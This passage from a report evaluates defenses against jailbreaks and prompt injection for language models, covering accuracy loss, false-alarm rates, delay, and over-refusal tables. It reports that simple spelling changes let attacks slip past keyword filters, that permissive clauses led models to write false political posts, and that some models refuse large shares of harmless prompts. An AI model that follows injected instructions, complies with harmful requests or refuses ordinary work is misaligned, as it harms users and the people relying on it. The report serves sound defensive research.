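The researchers also ran each defense on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. GPT-4o graded open-ended answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and depth. Each cell lists results for Gemma, Qwen and Llama, in that order.

| Defense | MMLU (% correct) | GSM8K (% correct) | Answer quality |
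|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 / 72 / 75 | 92 / 93 / 88 | 4.70 / 4.58 / 4.56 |
| Self-reminder | 68 / 75 / 68 | 89 / 93 / 87 | 4.57 / 4.54 / 4.50 |
| Self-examination | 50 / 66 / 59 | 91 / 93 / 77 | 4.40 / 4.53 / 4.28 |
| Goal Prioritization | 51 / 61 / 51 | 83 / 88 / 87 | 3.92 / 3.92 / 4.08 |
| SAGE | 66 / 71 / 72 | 90 / 93 / 91 | 4.42 / 4.39 / 4.44 |

The accuracy lost to self-examination gives a rough false positive rate. The check either leaves an answer alone or replaces it with a fixed refusal, so accuracy falls only when it blocks a correct answer. Gemma's fall from 69% to 50% on MMLU means the check blocked about 28% of its correct answers. The same calculation gives 21% for Llama and 8% for Qwen. Llama also blocked about one in eight of its correct solutions to the mathematics problems.

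Goal Prioritization lowers scores differently, by changing how the model writes its answer. On Gemma, the grade for depth fell from 4.33 to 3.10 and for helpfulness from 4.87 to 3.79. SAGE lowered scores much less. Its largest drop on Gemma was in how engaging the answers were, from 4.79 to 3.90.

None of these three tests was designed to measure over-refusal, so SAGE's good scores do not show how it treats safe questions with alarming wording.

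### False alarms among a million requests

A false positive rate that looks tolerable on a test set can produce an enormous number of false alarms in real use, where harmful requests are much rarer. If a share π of requests is harmful, and a check has a true positive rate a and a false positive rate b, the share of its flags that are correct is:

πa / [πa + (1 − π)b]

The next table applies three measured pairs of rates to a hypothetical service that receives a million requests, of which one in a thousand is harmful. The first two pairs come from tests in which Llama-2-7B judged its own replies, either by answering a yes-or-no question or by repeating the reply, as in PARDEN. The third is for PolyGuard-8B, a guard model tested in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models. Of the 18 guard models compared there, it was among the few that kept both kinds of error fairly low when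 judging prompts.

| Check | True positive rate | False positive rate | Harmful items caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 90% | 24.8% | 900 | 247,752 | 0.36% |
| PolyGuard-8B | 90.4% | 9.11% | 904 | 91,009 | 1.0% |
| PARDEN | 90% | 2.0% | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |

All three checks catch about the same number of harmful items, but the yes-or-no question interrupts more than 12 times as many legitimate users as PARDEN. Even with PARDEN, about 22 of every 23 flags are false alarms. For half the flags to be correct at this true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%.

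Few published tests are large enough to measure a rate that low. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster used 552 harmless instructions, so a false alarm rate of 2.0% means about 11 false alarms. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1.1% to 3.5%.

The example also overstates the benefit of output checks, because it assumes that every harmful request gets a harmful reply. When the target refuses more of these requests, the check has fewer harmful replies to catch but does not raise fewer false alarms. If the target refuses 95% of harmful requests, only 50 harmful replies remain. PARDEN would catch 45 of these and still raise about 20,000 false alarms, so only 0.2% of its flags would be correct.

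How much false alarms matter depends on what the code does with flagged requests. Refusing 20,000 legitimate requests could drive users away, but sending about 2% of traffic to a slower, more accurate judge may be practical. Anthropic uses its probe this way.

### Delay and computing cost

A language model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate its output one token at a time, so adding a fixed instruction to a prompt usually adds less delay than asking for a written judgment. The designs also differ in how long the user waits for the first word.

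| Design | Extra text to read | Extra text to write | User sees the first word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | About 40 words | None | As usual |
| Judge-then-answer prompt | About 100 words for SAGE | A verdict or hidden thoughts, in some versions | After any hidden text |
| Self-check of the request, run first | The request and a question | A verdict | After the verdict |
| Self-check of the reply | The reply and a question | A verdict or a repetition | After the full reply and the check |
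| Separate model screening the request in parallel | The request and a question or policy | A verdict | After the verdict |

An output check delays the first word the most, unless the deployer judges the reply in pieces.

Ding, Kuang and colleagues timed the defenses on 100 prompts, half of them attacks. On Gemma, a prompt took an average of 17.3 seconds with the self-reminder, 27.1 with self-examination, 9.7 with Goal Prioritization and 7.0 with SAGE. Self-examination was slow partly because the model is asked to give an explanation as well as a verdict.

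SAGE's speed advantage over the self-reminder probably comes from refusing more attacks, since refusals are only a sentence or two long. Most of that advantage would disappear in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare. The researchers did not report response times without a defense, so their figures don't show how much delay each defense adds.

A small guard model can be very fast. *RealGuard* (2026) proposes a guard that reasons internally and compares it with models that classify the text directly. The direct classifiers took 29 milliseconds per input with 1 billion weights and 68 milliseconds with 8 billion. At the slower speed, a million requests handled one after another would take about 19 hours.

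Running the guard in parallel, as SelfDefend does, can hide this delay, but the deployer still has to pay for the extra computation. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measures the increase in peak GPU memory. At two bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter guard needs about 16 gigabytes for its weights alone. A self-check can reuse the target model's weights, but its extra calls use capacity that could serve other users.

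### Added safety text on current models

Most of the prompts in these comparisons date from 2023 to 2025, and newer models refuse more on their own. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) tested whether added text still helps. The system, developed at Intel, puts safety instructions around a model. It uses keyword rules to look for signs of an attack and add matching guidance. It also marks outside documents as untrusted data, a technique called spotlighting, and replaces some risky replies with a refusal.

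The system revises itself without changing the model's weights. A second language model reads the failures and proposes changes to the rules or the text, one at a time. Code keeps a change only if it improves results on a separate set of prompts without increasing harm or over-refusal beyond set limits.

In the second round of tests, the added text gave mixed results on GPT-5.3-Codex. Harmful requests succeeded 0.0% of the time without the system and 3.3% with it. Prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document the model has to process, succeeded 18.0% of the time without it and 10.0% with it. Both changes involve only a handful of replies, and neither was statistically significant.

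The apparent gain against injections disappeared in a later test. Khan and colleagues read the failures and found that most of the injections graded as successful were summaries that only mentioned the hidden instruction. After they corrected the grading model's rules and tested 290 new prompts, GPT-5.3-Codex followed no injections with or without the system. The earlier rise in harm also did not reappear, as the overall rate of unsafe replies was 2.3% without the system and 1.9% with it.

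### Why permissive instructions can backfire

An earlier version of Enmo Safety shows more clearly how safety text might increase harm. The revision process had added instructions to stop Claude Haiku 4.5 from refusing legitimate tasks, including one not to refuse requests on general legal grounds if they fell outside a list of harmful categories. Khan and colleagues found that such clauses act as permissions. Political misinformation was missing from the list, and Haiku wrote persuasive false posts that it had refused to write without the system.

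On GPT-5.3-Codex, the same version raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1.3% to 10.7%. The increase was not statistically significant with so few prompts, but it appeared on every set of harmful requests. The model already refused none of the harmless test prompts, so the clauses could not reduce over-refusal and could only make the model more permissive.

The researchers then restricted the permissive text to requests that the keyword rules did not flag as harmful. But these rules were weak. They flagged only 4 of 25 harmful tasks involving tools, and simple spelling changes cut the share of attacks they flagged from 38.7% to 0.4%. When an attack got past the rules, the model received a message that no harm had been detected. On disguised tool tasks, harmful completions rose from 0% without the system to 16% with it for Claude Haiku 5.5, and from 12% to 28% for Microsoft's MAI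 Code 1.1 Flash.

Rewording the message so that it no longer implied the request was safe lowered these rates to 0% and 8%. But removing or rewording the permissive text also raised refusals of harmless tool tasks by 4 to 28 percentage points across all four models tested. The original self-reminder avoids this danger because it grants no permissions. SAGE does tell the model to help with safe requests, but it leaves the model to judge which ones are safe.

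Khan and colleagues also tested six models on 225 attack prompts each. The system significantly lowered the rate of unsafe replies for the two models with the highest initial rates, from 12.9% to 7.1% for MAI Code 1.1 Flash and from 10.2% to 3.6% for Gemma 4 31B. The other four started between 4.0% and 5.3% and showed no significant change. The researchers ran 18 significance tests, so chance could easily have produced one of the two significant results.

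This pattern may be consistent with the 2023 finding that a self-reminder did little for Vicuna, the model with the weakest safety training. The weakest models in this test already refused or safely handled about nine attacks in ten, so they had safety training that the text could reinforce, and they still failed often enough for it to help.

*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge a defense by what it adds to the model's own safety. An ASR of 1% with the defense is a large improvement if the model's ASR was 60% without it, but not if it was 2%. The paper also finds that an agent's final reply can look safe after filtering while its planning, memory or tool use remains unsafe, so even a correct comparison of replies may miss harm.

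### Why a single safety score hides over-refusal

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured over-refusal and harmful answers separately in 21 open models without added defenses. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous as well as toxic ones:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
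|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Neither the rate of harmful answers nor the rate of refusals is enough to compare the models. Qwen and Llama-3 gave harmful answers about equally often, but Llama-3 refused 14 times as many harmless prompts. Airavata refused the most, yet it answered more than a tenth of the toxic prompts harmfully. Averaging the two error rates does not help much, because Llama-3 and Mistral get similar averages (5.7% and 6.9%) even though Llama-3 mostly errs by refusing harmless prompts and Mistral by answering harmful ones.

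Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03, practically zero. Making a given check stricter may still cause more false alarms. The models differ both in how strict they are and in how well they separate the two groups, and these differences can hide the trade-off in a comparison between models.

Protection and false-alarm scores both depend on the test. Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.56% of those in XSTest. Al Hasan and Biswas also had two language models grade the replies. The two graders' scores for how often each model refused harmless prompts correlated at 0.99, but their scores for how often it answered toxic prompts harmfully correlated at only 0.36. The grades differed mostly on replies that gave indirect help or combined help with a disclaimer, which are also the replies a general safety reminder tends to produce.
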